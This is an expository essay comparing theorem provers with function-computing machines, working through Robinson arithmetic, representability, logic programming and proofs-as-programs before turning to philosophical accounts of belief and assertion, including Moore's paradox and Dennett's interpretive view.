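# Theorem Provers, Function-Computing Machines and the Attribution of Belief

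## Two machines and the terms needed to compare them

A theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs of sentences in a formal system, such as a system of axioms for arithmetic. A function-computing machine takes an input and returns the corresponding output, as a pocket calculator returns 51 for 17 × 3. The exact theory of both dates from the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed mathematical definitions of what a mechanical procedure can do, which turned out to be equivalent. Philosophers are interested in whether either machine could have beliefs. To believe something is to take it to be true, so the theorem prover at first seems the better candidate, because it produces sentences, which are true or false, while a calculator produces numbers, which are neither. Whether it really is the better candidate is a question for logic and the philosophy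 of mind, and the question has more practical interest now that computers write fluent prose.

Two small machines can serve as examples. The first, a function-computing machine, takes a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) and returns 1 if the number is prime and 0 if it is not. The second, a theorem prover, takes no input. It starts from axioms of arithmetic, applies rules of logic to them, and prints one derivation after another, some of which end in sentences such as "17 is prime". The first machine's output of 1 for the number 17 and the second's sentence "17 is prime" are both correct because of the same arithmetical fact: 17 is prime, since it is greater than 1 and has no factors except 1 and itself.

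### The machine that returns 1

A function assigns exactly one output to each input. Doubling, for example, pairs 3 with 6. The prime-testing machine realises the function that pairs every prime with 1 and every other number with 0, which logicians call the characteristic function of the property of being prime. Peter Smith (2020), in *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems*, observes that a property and its characteristic function carry the same information, because both split the numbers into the same two groups. He adds that the choice of values is fairly arbitrary, and he follows Gödel in using 0 for yes and 1 for no. A machine built to Smith's convention would return 0 for 17 and test for primes just as well. The digit 1 therefore means "yes" only by a convention among the machine's users.

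An algorithm is a procedure for computing a function, and one function usually has many. To test whether 17 is prime, a machine might divide it by every number from 2 to 16 and look for a remainder of zero. It might stop at 4 instead, since 5 × 5 exceeds 17 and any factorisation into smaller numbers would have to include one below 5. Or it might use Wilson's theorem, by which a number n greater than 1 is prime exactly when n divides (1 × 2 × … × (n − 1)) + 1. For 17 that sum is 20,922,789,888,001, which is 17 × 1,230,752,346,353. These procedures differ but give the same answer for every number, so an observer who saw only inputs and outputs could not tell which was running.

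Boker and Dershowitz (2022), in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, rely on the same distinction between what a device computes and how it does so. They discuss the claim that every function a person or device can compute by following definite instructions can be computed by some Turing machine. A Turing machine is an abstract device that reads, writes and tests symbols on a tape and moves along it. They explain that, on the standard view, such a machine computes a function over finite strings of symbols, and that this function is partial because the machine may never halt on some inputs. The description of the prime tester is therefore slightly loose, because the machine strictly takes a numeral, such as "17" or the binary "10001", which its users read as a number.

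### The machine that prints derivations

The second machine prints sentences, and a sentence differs from the proposition it expresses. "17 is prime" and the German "17 ist eine Primzahl" have the same meaning, and that meaning is the proposition. Propositions are what people believe and what can be true or false, so two people can both believe that 17 is prime even if they have no language in common.

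A formal system consists of axioms, which it takes as starting points, and rules, which allow new sentences to follow from earlier ones. Robinson arithmetic, one of the weakest systems that logicians commonly study, has seven axioms. It writes 0 for zero and S for "the successor of", so that S0 is 1 and SS0 is 2. One axiom reads x + 0 = x, and another reads x + Sy = S(x + y). Among the rules of logic that come with the system is the rule that equals may replace equals. A derivation is a finite sequence of sentences in which each is an axiom, an instance of one, or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. Here is a whole derivation of 1 + 1 = 2:

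1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), an instance of x + Sy = S(x + y).
2. S0 + 0 = S0, an instance of x + 0 = x.
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, from lines 1 and 2, replacing equals by equals.

The last line of a derivation is a theorem of the system, so "1 + 1 = 2" is a theorem of Robinson arithmetic. "17 is prime" is also a theorem, with a much longer derivation. One way to derive it is to spell out the definition (17 is greater than 1, and no two numbers from 2 to 16 multiply to 17), then work out all 225 products and derive that each one differs from 17. This is tedious, but none of the steps is deeper in kind than the three above.

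A formal system must have a mechanical method for deciding whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. A machine can therefore always check a finished derivation line by line, but finding one is a different task. The entry also distinguishes deciding whether any given item belongs to a set from merely listing the set's members one after another. The prime tester decides whether a number is prime, while the prover lists the sentences it can prove. If its axioms are in order, the prover will never print "15 is prime", but however long one waits, the wait alone doesn't show that 15 is not prime. This does little harm with primes, since the prover will eventually print "15 is not prime", and whenever a machine can list both a set and everything outside it, a machine can also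 decide the set. Some sets can be listed but not decided, however, which limits how far the prover's work can be turned into the tester's.

Two further terms apply to a system as a whole. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. One that proved both "17 is prime" and "17 is not prime" would be inconsistent, and by the usual rules of logic it would then prove every sentence in its language. A system is sound if everything it proves is true under the intended interpretation, so one that proved "15 is prime", read in the ordinary way, would be unsound. Every sound system is consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, Robinson arithmetic is so weak that it remains consistent when the axiom "some number is its own successor" is added. The enlarged system is unsound, because no natural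 number is its own successor. A prover running on it would print a false sentence even though it had made no mistake in the derivation.

This is why Smith warns against taking "prove" to mean "establish as true". Logicians say that a theory proves a sentence whenever the sentence can be correctly derived from the theory's assumptions, even if those assumptions are, in Smith's words, "contentious or plain false or downright absurd". He often writes "derive" instead to avoid the confusion.

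Smith also treats a formal language as having a syntax, which determines which strings of symbols are sentences, and an interpretation, which determines the conditions under which each sentence is true. The prover's rules operate only on the syntax, so a program can apply "equals may replace equals" by matching shapes, whatever they stand for. The printed sentence therefore resembles the digit 1 in that each depends on an interpretation that the machine's steps don't use. But "17 is prime" has parts, one naming a number and one standing for a property, and interpreting a small number of such parts fixes the truth conditions of an unlimited number of sentences. The digit 1 has no such parts, so to learn which proposition goes with it, one has to know the input and what the machine is for.

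### Belief

Philosophers classify belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition. Hoping, doubting and fearing are others. Different people can hold different attitudes to the same proposition, as when one student believes that 17 is prime and a classmate doubts it. Belief differs from the other attitudes partly in its relation to truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, revised 2023) contrasts it with desire, noting that someone who believes a falsehood has made a mistake, whereas someone who desires what is not the case has not made a mistake of that sort. Some philosophers go further and hold that a state must be answerable to truth in this way to be a belief.

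Beliefs also affect how a person acts and reasons. Someone who believes that 17 is prime, and who has 17 chairs to set out in several equal rows of more than one chair, will give up the plan or fetch another chair. If told that no prime above 2 is even, the same person will conclude that 17 is odd. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) describes the usual view, on which beliefs typically arise in response to evidence, lead people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the beliefs were true, and serve as fixed points in reasoning. The claim about evidence is the most disputed. Clinical delusions and some religious and political convictions resist evidence but behave like beliefs in other respects, and philosophers disagree over whether they are beliefs or states of a different kind.

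Which machines count as believers depends partly on which of three accounts of belief one accepts. Representationalism holds that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right role in reasoning and action. Dispositionalism holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and react as if it were true, whatever the system's internal structure. Interpretationism holds that a system has the beliefs whose attribution best explains and predicts its behaviour. Mandelbaum and Ballarini report that much of the older literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on a strongly dispositionalist view or in a borrowed sense. They think large language models challenge that assumption, because a system with sufficiently complex representations might qualify under a wider range of theories.

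### What a language model computes

A language model is a trained network that takes a sequence of text tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The network turns each token in the sequence into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic whose coefficients were set during training. After "17 is a", it might give "prime" a probability of 0.6 and "number" a probability of 0.1 (the figures are invented). A separate routine picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again, and repeating this produces sentences and paragraphs. The network by itself is a function-computing machine, like the prime tester, because the same tokens give, in principle, the same probabilities. The complete system prints sentences, like the prover, but no fixed list of axioms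 and rules determines which ones, and the random draw means that one prompt can lead to different texts. Boker and Dershowitz note that random computations of this sort do not strictly compute a function, and that where the right answer is very likely to come out, the common remedy is to count the most likely outcome as the value. Treating the random draw as a further input also makes the whole system a function. The 0.6 is the probability that "prime" comes next in the text, and reading it as a degree of confidence that 17 is prime would take further argument.

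### Three questions

Asking whether the prime tester and the prover are "the same kind of system" raises at least three questions, which may have different answers.

The mathematical question is whether either machine can do something that no adaptation of the other can. It concerns functions, algorithms and sets of theorems, and it has exact answers that do not depend on what anyone uses the machines for.

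Suppose an engineer adds one step to the prime tester so that it prints the input followed by "is prime" instead of 1. Mathematically, this only changes the labels. But given 17, the machine now prints the same sentence as the prover, and a reader might take it as a claim about 17. If the prover puts a proposition forward as true, it is not obvious why the altered tester doesn't, or why the original tester doesn't when it comes with a manual explaining what 1 means. Settling this requires an account of how asserting a proposition differs from expressing it, which comparing the functions the machines compute will not provide.

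The question about belief is whether either machine has a state that is directed at the proposition that 17 is prime and plays enough of the role that belief plays in people. Whether the machine outputs sentences does not settle this. A station loudspeaker can announce that the train is late, but nobody thinks the loudspeaker believes it. People can also hold beliefs they never state, such as the Muscovite in the encyclopedia's entry on belief who, in 1937, thinks Stalin's purges are morally wrong but keeps quiet.

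## How far proving theorems and computing functions are interchangeable

There are exact translations between machines like the prover and machines like the prime tester. One can describe any theorem prover as computing a function, and write out any finished computation of a function as a proof. Logicians worked out the basic results in the 1930s, and computer scientists later built programming languages on related ideas.

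### The prover as a function

A prover for Robinson arithmetic can work through all derivations in a fixed order, shorter ones first and alphabetically among those of equal length. It can then be described as computing a function that takes a positive integer n and returns a sentence, the nth theorem the prover prints. One finds this value by running the prover until it has printed n theorems. Robinson arithmetic has infinitely many theorems, so the prover always reaches the nth, and the function is total, which means that it has a value for every input.

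Someone who uses a prover usually wants a different function, one that takes a sentence and returns a proof of it. The prover can compute this function by going through the same list of derivations until one ends in the required sentence. By 1930, the doctoral dissertations of Kurt Gödel and Jacques Herbrand had each given a constructive method of this kind, which finds a proof of any logically true proposition, as *Logic and Logic Programming* (1992) recounts. If a sentence has no proof, the search may never end, so the function from sentences to proofs is partial.

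Adding a time limit, after which the machine returns "not a theorem", does not solve the problem. The engineer would need a computable rule giving, for each sentence, the greatest length that its shortest proof could have, and such a rule would make theoremhood in Robinson arithmetic decidable. The Open Logic Project's *Representability in Q*, a textbook chapter on Robinson arithmetic (Q for short), shows that theoremhood is undecidable by way of the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given Turing machine, started on a given input, ever stops. Turing proved that no machine solves this problem in every case. For any machine and input, one can write an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when a complete, halting run exists. If the machine halts, the run is a finite list of steps, and Robinson arithmetic has a derivation that verifies the list and so proves the sentence.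 If the machine does not halt, the sentence is false, and Robinson arithmetic does not prove it because the system is sound. A machine that decided theoremhood would therefore solve the halting problem. It follows that no machine computes the function that pairs each theorem with 1 and every other sentence with 0, even though the function is well defined.

Primality avoids this problem, because Robinson arithmetic proves either "n is prime" or "n is not prime" for every number n. In such cases, the Open Logic Project turns a prover into a tester by searching for a proof and a disproof at the same time and answering according to which it finds.

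These descriptions mix numbers with sentences. To treat everything as a function on numbers, logicians follow Gödel and give each sentence and each derivation a code number. The choice of code matters. If a code assigned even numbers to theorems and odd numbers to all other sentences, a machine could decide whether a sentence is a theorem from the last digit of its number. Such codes exist mathematically, but no machine can compute the number of a given sentence in one of them. With Gödel's codes, a machine can compute the number from the sentence and the sentence from the number. Boker and Dershowitz, in *The Church-Turing Thesis over Arbitrary Domains*, find that the thesis is, on the face of it, not well defined for domains other than the numbers, so they begin by asking how to represent a domain's members.

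### Computations written as proofs

The translation in the other direction starts from a function and ends in a derivation. Let f be a total computable function on the natural numbers. A formula F(x, y) represents f in Robinson arithmetic if, whenever f(n) = m, the system proves two sentences:

1. F(n, m).
2. For every y, if F(n, y), then y = m.

In these sentences, n and m stand for numerals. The first sentence gives the function's value and the second rules out all others. Without the second, the formula y = y would represent every function, since the system proves m = m for every m.

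By the representability theorem, every total computable function has such a formula, and only computable functions do. For addition the formula is y = x₁ + x₂. For the prime tester it is a longer formula, P(x, y). The system proves P(17, 1) and P(15, 0), and proves in each case that no other value of y satisfies the formula.

A proof that covers all computable functions needs an exact meaning for "computable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains that the thesis lets us replace the informal claim that a method exists with the claim that the function belongs to a precisely defined set. The Open Logic Project builds every function in this set from a few basic ones, including successor, addition, multiplication and a test for equality, using composition and minimisation. Composition feeds the output of one function into another. If the formulas G and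 H represent the functions g and h, then "there is a y such that G(x, y) and H(y, z)" represents h(g(x)) = z. Minimisation looks for the least number at which a given function returns 0, and its formula states that the function returns 0 at y and at no smaller number.

In a definition by recursion, the value at n + 1 depends on the value at n. Gödel expressed such definitions without a third operation by packing a whole sequence of values into two numbers. The pair 15 and 6, for instance, codes the sequence 1, 2. Dividing 15 by 1 + 6 leaves remainder 1, and dividing it by 1 + (2 × 6) leaves remainder 2. With this code, "there is a sequence of values that starts correctly and in which each follows from the last" becomes a statement about numbers, which the language of arithmetic can express.

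Every representable function is computable, because a theorem prover can compute it. Given n, the prover goes through the derivations until one ends in F(n, m) for some numeral m, and returns m. The search ends because the system proves F(n, m) for the correct value of m. It cannot return a wrong value, because the system would then prove that two different numbers are equal, which Robinson arithmetic cannot do because it is consistent.

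*What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) describes the corresponding result for Peano arithmetic as Turing completeness, the programmer's term for a language's ability to express every computation. Peano arithmetic is Robinson arithmetic plus the principle of mathematical induction, which is not needed for this result. Robinson arithmetic proves every numerical instance of x + y = y + x, such as 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, but does not prove that the equation holds for all x and y. Peano arithmetic proves the general law, and standard set theory proves a great deal more. Yet the Open Logic Project notes that the same functions are representable in all three. A weak prover and a strong one are therefore equivalent when used as calculators, even though the strong one proves general laws that the weak one cannot.

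### Addition as a logic program

Nobody would add numbers by searching through derivations in Robinson arithmetic. In 1972 Robert Kowalski, a logician working in Edinburgh, and Alain Colmerauer, a computer scientist in Marseille, arrived at a form of logic in which the search for a proof behaves much like an ordinary program. Its sentences are Horn clauses, which Kowalski (2014), in *History of Logic Programming*, writes in the form "A if B₁ and … and Bₙ". When n is 0, A holds unconditionally. Addition was one of the first cases for which he found efficient axioms, as Kowalski (1988), in *The Early Years of Logic Programming*, recalls. Two clauses are enough:

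- plus(0, y, y)
- plus(s(x), y, s(z)) if plus(x, y, z)

Here s is the successor function, and plus(x, y, z) means that x + y = z. The first clause means that 0 + y = y, and the second means that if x + y = z, then (x + 1) + y = z + 1. To add 2 and 1, the user enters the goal plus(s(s(0)), s(0), w), where w stands for the sum. At each step the system finds a clause whose conclusion matches the goal, substitutes for variables to make the two identical, and replaces the goal with the clause's conditions. Each use of a clause gets fresh variables, marked here by subscripts.

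1. The goal plus(s(s(0)), s(0), w) does not match the first clause, because s(s(0)) is not 0. It matches the conclusion of the second, plus(s(x₁), y₁, s(z₁)), with x₁ = s(0), y₁ = s(0) and w = s(z₁). The new goal is plus(s(0), s(0), z₁).
2. This again matches the second clause, with x₂ = 0, y₂ = s(0) and z₁ = s(z₂). The new goal is plus(0, s(0), z₂).
3. This matches the first clause, plus(0, y₃, y₃), with y₃ = s(0) and z₂ = s(0). The clause has no conditions, so no goal remains.

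Combining the substitutions gives w = s(z₁) = s(s(z₂)) = s(s(s(0))), which is 3. The same steps in reverse order derive 2 + 1 = 3. The first clause gives 0 + 1 = 1, and using the second clause twice gives 1 + 1 = 2 and then 2 + 1 = 3. The clauses state a relation between three numbers, and the goal determines which function the system computes from it. For example, given the goal plus(x, s(0), s(s(s(0)))), the system uses the same two clauses to subtract 1 from 3.

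The clauses supply only half of what representability requires. They imply that 2 + 1 = 3, but not that 2 + 1 is not 4, because both clauses would also be true if plus held of every three numbers. Given the goal 2 + 1 = 4, the system tries every match, fails, and returns "no", a convention programmers call negation as failure. The "no" amounts to a denial that 2 + 1 = 4 only for someone who takes the two clauses as a complete definition of addition. Kowalski treats this as a recurring problem in the field, since solving a goal might mean showing that it is true under every interpretation that makes the program true, or under the intended one.

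Pat Hayes, a colleague of Kowalski's in Edinburgh, held a more general thesis, that computation is controlled deduction. He claimed in 1973 that an interpreter for a programming language has the same structure as a theorem prover for a logical language. Kowalski acknowledges that Hayes had been arguing along these lines before him. In Kowalski's formula, "algorithm = logic + control", the logic is the set of clauses, and the control is the strategy for choosing which goal to work on and which clause to try. Hayes wanted programmers to leave the logic alone and adjust the control, using a separate language. Prolog, the programming language that came out of the work in Marseille, has a fixed control. It takes goals and clauses in the order the programmer wrote them and follows one line of search to its end before trying another, so its users adjust the logic instead.

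Adding a clause to the program for addition shows the role of control. The clause "plus(x, y, z) if plus(y, x, z)" is true and yields no new sums, since the order of addition makes no difference. If the clause comes last in the program, Prolog returns 3 for the goal 2 + 1 = w. If it comes first, Prolog replaces that goal with 1 + 2 = w, then with 2 + 1 = w again, and never stops, even though the same sums can be derived from both programs. Kowalski notes that strategies which explore all lines of search side by side avoid this defect but use much more memory.

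Kowalski wrote in 1988 that he valued most "the discovery that computation could be subsumed by deduction". Hewitt (2009), in *Middle History of Logic Programming*, replies that deduction cannot subsume computation in general, because computers receive messages from outside while they are running. If two people try to withdraw the last £50 from a shared account at the same moment, the result depends on whose request arrives first, which cannot be deduced from earlier information. This is a good objection to Kowalski's claim as he worded it, but it does not affect functions, because their inputs are all in place before the computation begins. Once someone has recorded the order of arrival, it can serve as a further input, and the outcome follows by deduction.

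In *Formal proofs are not just deduction steps* (2016), a post on the blog Mathematics and Computation, the mathematician Andrej Bauer objects to translating computation into deduction even where the translation works. To compute 2 + 2 by deduction, one derives 2 + 2 = 4, but he asks how one would know which equation to derive without having calculated the answer. Logic programming can answer this objection, since the goal contains a variable and the search finds its value. His stronger objection is that the way to check someone else's calculation independently is to run it again, so one can trust it without a proof that records its steps as a chain of equations.

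### Proofs as programs

In logic programming, the machine computes by searching for a proof. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a finished proof is itself a program, so Kowalski distinguishes systems based on it from logic programming. Each proposition corresponds to a type of data, and each proof of the proposition to an item of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair consisting of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

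One can prove "if A and B, then B and A" by assuming "A and B", inferring B and then A, and combining them into "B and A". The corresponding program receives a pair (a, b), takes out b and then a, and returns (b, a). It also works on data that have nothing to do with logic, and turns (17, 1) into (1, 17). Running a program corresponds to simplifying a proof. Someone with a proof of A and a proof of B could combine them into a proof of "A and B" and then apply the argument above, or could combine them directly in the opposite order. Running the program on the pair (a, b) corresponds to replacing the first of these proofs with the second, which is shorter.

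The correspondence is simplest for constructive logic, in which a proof that something exists has to produce an example. A constructive proof that for every n there is a larger prime is a program that takes n and returns a larger prime. One such proof, following Euclid, multiplies the numbers from 1 to n, adds 1, and takes the smallest factor above 1, so for 3 it returns 7. Another tests n + 1, n + 2 and so on until it finds a prime, using Euclid's argument only to show that the search must end, so for 3 it returns 5. The two proofs establish the same theorem but compute different functions, so a list of the sentences that a system proves does not determine what its proofs compute. Mathematics and Computation makes a related complaint about ordinary mathematical writing, in which a theorem of the form "there is an x such that …" leaves out the construction in its proof, although the rest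 of the text often uses it.

Checking a finished proof is also a computation. The checker takes a derivation and a sentence, and returns 1 if the derivation is correct and ends in that sentence, and 0 if not. For the three-line derivation of 1 + 1 = 2, it compares the first two lines with the axioms, tests whether the third follows from them by replacing equals with equals, and returns 1. If someone changed the last line to S0 + S0 = SSS0, it would return 0. The checker always finishes because a derivation has finitely many lines. The Open Logic Project classes this relation between derivations and sentences as primitive recursive, which means roughly that a program can compute it using only loops with a limit fixed in advance.

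The checker is thus the same type of machine as the prime tester, and a sentence is a theorem exactly when there is some derivation for which the checker, given both, returns 1. Present-day proof kernels also check proofs, often using more compact evidence than a full derivation. *What is a formal proof?* (Mathematics and Computation, 2016) describes the purpose of formal proofs as convincing machines, and indirectly humans, of mathematical truths. In this sense, a proof convinces a checker when the checker returns 1.

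### What the translations leave out

The translations match inputs with outputs and computations with derivable sentences, but they do not preserve how a machine reaches its output. *A natural axiomatization of computability and proof of Church's Thesis* (Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) describes the standard definitions of computability as picking out the same functions "extensionally", that is, as pairings of inputs and outputs. Representability is extensional too. A formula based on trial division and a formula based on Wilson's theorem can both represent the prime tester's function. For any particular number, such as 17, Robinson arithmetic proves that the two formulas give the same value. The statement that they agree for all numbers needs a separate proof, which Robinson arithmetic is unlikely to provide, since it cannot prove even that x + y = y + x.

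More importantly, a proof that a machine outputs a sentence P is not a proof of P. Suppose an engineer builds a machine that ignores its input and prints "15 is prime". Because the function it computes is computable, Robinson arithmetic, with sentences coded as numbers, proves that the machine outputs "15 is prime". It also proves that 15 is not prime. These two theorems are consistent, just as an accurate newspaper report of a politician's false statement is consistent with the facts.

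Getting from one to the other requires the further premise that the machine's output is true. For the prime tester, the premise is that for every x, if the procedure returns 1 for x, then x is prime. Peano arithmetic proves this, given a suitable formula for the procedure. It also proves that the procedure returns 1 for 17, so it follows that 17 is prime. For the engineer's machine, the premise is false. For a theorem prover, the premise is that its formal system is sound. By a theorem of Gödel's, a consistent system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness.

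Mike Shulman's *What is a formal proof* (2016) illustrates how to argue for soundness. One rule of logic allows the conclusion C from "A or B" if C follows from A and also from B. If "A or B" is true, the ordinary meaning of "or" implies that at least one of the two is true, so C is true in either case. Arguing this way for each rule shows that every derivation from true axioms ends in a true statement. The checker does its work without using the meaning of "or", on which this argument depends.

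Whether a machine has made an error similarly depends on more than its steps. Consider a tester that returns 1 for every odd number above 1 and 0 for every other number. As a prime tester, it is wrong about 2, 9 and 15. As a tester for odd numbers above 1, it has no faults, and a complete list of its inputs and outputs gives no reason to prefer either description. Mathematics and Computation distinguishes whether a computer runs a program faithfully from whether the program computes the intended object. It recommends that anyone who needs to know whether the program computes the intended object state a criterion of correctness and prove that the program meets it. Whoever wants the program has to supply that criterion.

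Whether a theorem is false also depends on how one interprets it. For example, adding "some number is its own successor" to Robinson arithmetic makes the system unsound when its sentences are about the natural numbers. But one can also interpret them as being about the natural numbers together with one infinite element, which stays the same when 1 is added to it. If addition and multiplication are suitably extended to this element, the new axiom and every theorem are true. The prover prints the same lines under either interpretation. However, the ordinary meanings of "number" and "successor" are enough to find the prover's mistakes, while finding the tester's requires knowing which function its makers intended it to compute.

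## What makes a machine's output an assertion

Calling the prover mistaken when it prints a false sentence assumes that it put the sentence forward as true, and that assumption needs an argument. A dictionary of quotations contains many false sentences, but they are not mistakes, because the compiler reports only that somebody wrote them. Gottlob Frege, the German logician who devised the first modern system of logic, thought the difference between expressing a proposition and putting it forward as true was important enough to mark with a symbol. Most later accounts of assertion start from his work.

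### Content and force

Frege separated three things a person can do with a proposition, which he called a thought. To grasp the thought that 17 is prime is to understand it without taking a view. To judge it is to acknowledge that it is true, and to assert it is to make that judgement known. Someone who asks "Is 17 prime?" has grasped the thought but not judged it. In the notation Frege published in 1879, a horizontal line before a formula presents a content for consideration. A vertical stroke at the left end of the line, the judgement stroke, marks the writer's judgement that the content is true. Philosophers use the term "assertoric force" for what the vertical stroke marks.

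Adding the word "true" to a sentence cannot mark it as an assertion, as the stroke does. Frege pointed out that anyone who asserts that 2 and 3 make 5 thereby asserts that it is true that 2 and 3 make 5, so the extra words add nothing. Nor do they supply assertoric force where it is missing. An actor who cries "It is true that the king is dead!" asserts no more than one who cries "The king is dead!", and Frege compared such assertions to stage thunder.

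In 1965 the British philosopher Peter Geach gave the name "the Frege point" to the principle that a proposition stays the same whether or not anyone asserts it. Take the sentence "If 17 is prime, then 17 chairs will not fill several equal rows of more than one chair." Someone who says this does not assert that 17 is prime. If the speaker then adds "17 is prime", it follows that the chairs will not fill such rows, but only if "17 is prime" has the same content inside the conditional as it has alone. If asserting the words changed their meaning, the argument would equivocate, like one that uses "bank" for a riverside in one line and a lender in the next. The force of an assertion must therefore come from something other than its content.

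A prover's printout contains unasserted sentences too. To prove "17 is prime" by contradiction, a program may first write down "17 is not prime" as an assumption, derive a contradiction from it, and conclude that 17 is prime. The program records which lines rest on assumptions, and only the lines that rest on none are theorems. This record partly serves the purpose of Frege's stroke, since it separates what is proved from what is only assumed. But a logician who thinks an axiom is false may still run a prover on it to see what follows, and the program will then mark as theorems many sentences that no one using it accepts.

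Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish logician whose type theory builds on the correspondence between proofs and programs, distinguishes propositions from judgements. He explains in *On the Meanings of the Logical Constants* that logical operations such as "and" apply to propositions, whereas rules of inference apply to judgements. "And" joins "17 is prime" and "17 is odd" into one longer proposition. The corresponding rule allows someone who has judged each part true to judge the whole true.

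Martin-Löf (2016), in *Judgement and Inference*, follows the philosopher R. M. Hare in dividing Frege's force into two components. One is the mood, which makes a sentence suitable for asserting instead of, say, commanding or wishing. The other is the making of the judgement. A person can consider the judgement that 17 is prime, mood included, without making it. Martin-Löf stresses that the making is not part of what the sentence means. It follows that no further symbol can supply it. An engineer could have the prover print "I hereby assert that" before every theorem, and an actor could read the printout aloud without asserting anything. Similarly, printing "17 is prime" in place of 1 gives the prime tester's output the mood of an assertion, but leaves open whether anyone or anything has made one.

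### What a speaker does in asserting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the surface properties of assertions, by which hearers recognise them, from the deep properties that make something an assertion. Use of the indicative mood is a surface property, and the prover's sentences have it. Philosophers disagree about the deep properties. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) counts six main views, one of which, the grammatical view, appeals to no deep properties and identifies assertions by the declarative sentences people use to make them. An obvious difficulty for this view is that actors on stage utter declarative sentences without asserting them.

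On another view, to assert something is to express a belief. Liars assert things they do not believe, so "expressing" has to mean something like presenting oneself as believing. A liar who says that the train has left deceives people by presenting himself as believing it. The station loudspeaker makes the same sounds without presenting itself as believing anything, although the announcer who speaks through it may present himself as believing that the train has left.

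The commitment view goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who set it out in 1902–03. Martin-Löf adopts it to explain assertoric force. A speaker who asserts something takes on an obligation to vouch for it. Other people gain the right to ask the speaker to make good on it, and may blame a speaker who cannot. Martin-Löf accepts the surprising result that logic, so far as it deals with inference and proof, rests on notions from ethics. He treats the content of an assertion as objective and everything to do with its force as part of the act. He notes that many logicians prefer to study only propositions, truth and consequence, where ethical notions do not arise.

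Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, argues that becoming committed to a proposition is not sufficient for asserting it. One reason to agree is that people are committed to more than they assert. Someone who asserts that 17 is a prime above 2 is committed to its being odd, and would have to retract the assertion if 17 turned out to be even, but may never have said or thought anything about odd numbers.

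A fourth group of philosophers identifies assertion by a rule that governs it. According to the knowledge norm, as PhilPapers' *Norms of Assertion* formulates it, one must assert something only if one knows it. Rival norms require less, such as justified belief or only truth, and some philosophers doubt that there is any such norm. A speaker who breaks the rule still asserts, as a footballer who commits a foul is still playing football. On these accounts, to assert is to be subject to the rule, so they need a test for which systems are subject to it. A clock is not, for example, since it breaks no rule of conversation when it shows the wrong time.

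### Raining, but not believed to be

In 1942 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is odd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." Philosophers now usually use the example "It is raining, but I don't believe it." A speaker cannot sensibly assert this sentence, even though it is not a contradiction, since it can rain while the speaker doesn't believe that it is raining. Anybody else could report that fact without sounding odd, and the speaker could report it a day later or suppose it for the sake of argument.

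Since the content is consistent, the trouble must lie in the act of asserting it, and it disappears when the act is different. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which uses the paradox to test language models, describes a pupil named Robin whose teacher asks her to read the line "It is raining" from a worksheet. If Robin reads it out and adds that she doesn't believe it, no one should be puzzled, because reading a sentence aloud does not involve vouching for it.

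On the belief-expression view, the sentence is odd simply because its first half presents the speaker as believing that it is raining and its second half denies this. Under the knowledge norm, the speaker would have to know both halves. But anyone who knows that it is raining also believes it, so the second half would be false, and nobody can know a falsehood. The oddity is harder to explain on the commitment view, because the two halves can both be true and a speaker could be committed to both. Defenders of this view can say that the speaker offers to defend a claim while reporting that whatever grounds there are for it have not persuaded them.

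A norm weaker than knowledge may even permit some sentences of this form. Zheng and colleagues discuss the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's account, on which one should assert something only if it is reasonable for one to believe it, and at least partly because it is reasonable. A visitor to a glass skywalk might have read the inspection reports and watched hundreds of people cross, yet keep stepping back and expecting the glass to give way. By saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is", the visitor would express both good evidence and a doubt that the evidence has not removed. If the visitor may properly say this, a person can sincerely assert something they have grounds for but do not believe. This matters for a prover because its derivations are a kind of ground.

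Suppose an engineer extends the prover's language so that it can express "this machine believes that 17 is prime", and adds the negation of that sentence as an axiom. The prover will eventually print "17 is prime, and this machine does not believe that 17 is prime". If the machine has no beliefs, this line is true, and a sound system can prove it. The line seems absurd only if the reader treats the machine as speaking for itself. If the reader treats it as the engineer's report about a machine, it is as ordinary as Robin's worksheet.

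### Whether the output says anything at all

All of these accounts presuppose that an asserted sentence has content, which is disputed when the sentence comes from a machine. Dennett (1981) addresses this in "The Abilities of Men and Machines", an essay in *Brainstorms* (first published in 1978) in which he argues against attempts to use Gödel's theorem to show that minds are not machines. He holds that logic constrains "what we are to count as defensible descriptions or interpretations of things", rather than directly constraining the things themselves, and that a device is a theorem prover only under an interpretation.

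Dennett's example is a machine that two investigators find processing a paper tape. They take it apart, put it back together, and agree on which marks are symbols and which rules the machine follows. One reads the symbols as numbers and concludes that the machine finds prime factors. The other reads them as the vocabulary of a formal language and concludes that the machine proves theorems, using the input to generate candidate proofs. Dennett regards this as a purely semantic disagreement about the same Turing machine.

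In a second case, two investigators predict the same motions from a device but disagree more deeply, about which motions are symbols and which are mistakes. One describes the device as a square-root extractor with a faulty program, which goes wrong for some inputs above a hundred, and with poor engineering, since it misreads the tape when tipped on its side. The other says it detects symmetries in the pattern of holes and describes them in a variant of Morse code. On this description, tipping the device is a legitimate change of input, and its only defect is one cog that ought to have a bend in it. Dennett denies that the designer's intentions fix the facts about the device, though asking the designer might end the argument. If the second investigator buys the device and uses it to classify symmetries, it is as genuine a symmetry classifier as one built for the purpose.

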